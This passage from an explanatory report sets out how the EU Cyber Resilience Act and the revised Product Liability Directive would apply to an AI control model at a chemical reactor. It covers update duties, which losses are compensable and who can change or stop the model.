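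Both standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and manufacturers owe the same duties to every customer, so it protects a small water utility without negotiation. The Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network. It also covers cloud processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it. If a plant gateway relies on its manufacturer's cloud model, the Act would therefore cover the model's servers, but it might not cover a separate cloud service.

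As adopted in 2024, the Act takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product, or of a severe security incident. They also have to inform affected users. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, including:

- designing the product to be secure and assessing its risks;
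- fixing weaknesses during a support period, normally of at least five years;
- keeping a list of the main software components;
- supplying security fixes separately from new functions, where technically feasible.

The last duty would help most at the reactor, since the control engineer could install an urgent fix without accepting a model that treats missing readings differently. The manufacturer has to keep a component list for the authorities but doesn't have to give it to customers, so a company that wants the list still has to ask for it in the contract. Products sold before December 2027 are mostly exempt from the later duties unless their makers substantially modify them, but the reporting duty covers them too.

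### The Product Liability Directive and software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers who compensates people harmed by defective products. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The adopted text, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), treats software as a product whether it is installed on a device, run in the cloud or supplied by subscription. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product.

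The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still govern older products. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says a later "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules, but under the directive an update must itself be a substantial modification. Where product safety rules set no test for this, a substantial modification is a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee and that creates or increases a danger. The Sunday update might meet that test.

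Injured people mostly have to rely on national laws that implement the directive, and many countries are late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished and found no significant progress in 13 countries. The count leaves out Germany, which published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

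Britain is only considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a Law Commission consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. The EU planned a separate directive on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes that defence for defects in software, updates and connected services that remain within the manufacturer's control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. The developer could therefore be liable for the Sunday update even if the AI was sound when the plant bought it. A product that can't stay safe when it loses its internet connection may also be defective, which gives vendors another reason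 to accept the fifth demand in the joint guidance.

The price-feed error is harder to classify. The directive treats a digital service as part of a product if the manufacturer controls the service and the product needs it for one of its functions. Its example is live traffic data in a navigation system. If the AI vendor had supplied the electricity prices as part of its product, the wrong unit might make the product defective. But at the reactor, the company chose the energy supplier, and a vendor doesn't become responsible for a service merely by making a connection possible. An injured worker could still argue that software which accepts a price of 0.08 without checking it is itself defective.

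### Compensation and the power to prevent

Suppose the safeguards had failed after the Sunday update and the reactor had exploded. If a court found that the AI was defective and had caused the explosion, the directive would cover only some of the losses.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The control-room operator's burns | Yes | Personal injury |
| A neighbour's damaged house | Yes | Private property |
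| The reactor | No | Property used only for professional purposes |
| Six months of lost production | No | Purely economic loss, and only people can claim, not companies |
| Corrupted plant records | No | Data used for professional purposes |

The vendor's disclaimers would not protect it from a claim by the burned operator, because no contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. They might well protect it from the operating company's claim for the reactor, which would depend on the contract and national law. The company therefore has more to lose from the disclaimers than its workers do, and its lawyers should read them before the plant manager decides how much production to entrust to the AI.

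The company that owns the reactor could also be a defendant. Under the directive, a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, or who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. If the company's data-science team retrained the model so heavily that the changes created a new danger, a neighbour might claim against the company as well as the original developer. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the neighbour can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves.

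These payments would not have cooled the reactor. The developer might owe the operator compensation for years of lost earnings, but on Tuesday afternoon it couldn't see the valve or cut the flow of raw material. The operator could do both but couldn't repair the model. Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the German government links liability to control because manufacturers that keep control through updates can still prevent defects after the sale. A developer can correct how its model treats missing readings, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to test for this, but it can't prevent deposits in a cooling jacket it has never seen.

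The threat of liability is also a weak safeguard against rare explosions. A small developer might decide that an accident expected once every 10,000 years is too unlikely to plan for, and could go bankrupt before paying if one happened. The directive lets countries use public or private compensation schemes when a liable company is insolvent, but these schemes help people only after they are hurt.

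Control over updates can also shift part of the liability. If the plant chooses not to install a safety fix, the developer may no longer be liable for harm the fix would have prevented. The control engineer should still have the right to delay an update, but needs to record why, and somebody has to review the delay before it becomes permanent.

Matheson advises makers of medicines and medical devices to ask three questions about each digital part that affects safety: who can change it, who checks how well it works, and who orders a fix when something goes wrong. The reactor's owner can answer these questions for the model. The developer changes it, the data-science team and the control engineer review it, and the control-room operator can stop it at any time. A contractor with whom the plant had no agreement could change the account that someone used at 9:40 p.m. The CISO can disable that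 account today and have the next contract require the plant's approval before anyone uses a new account.
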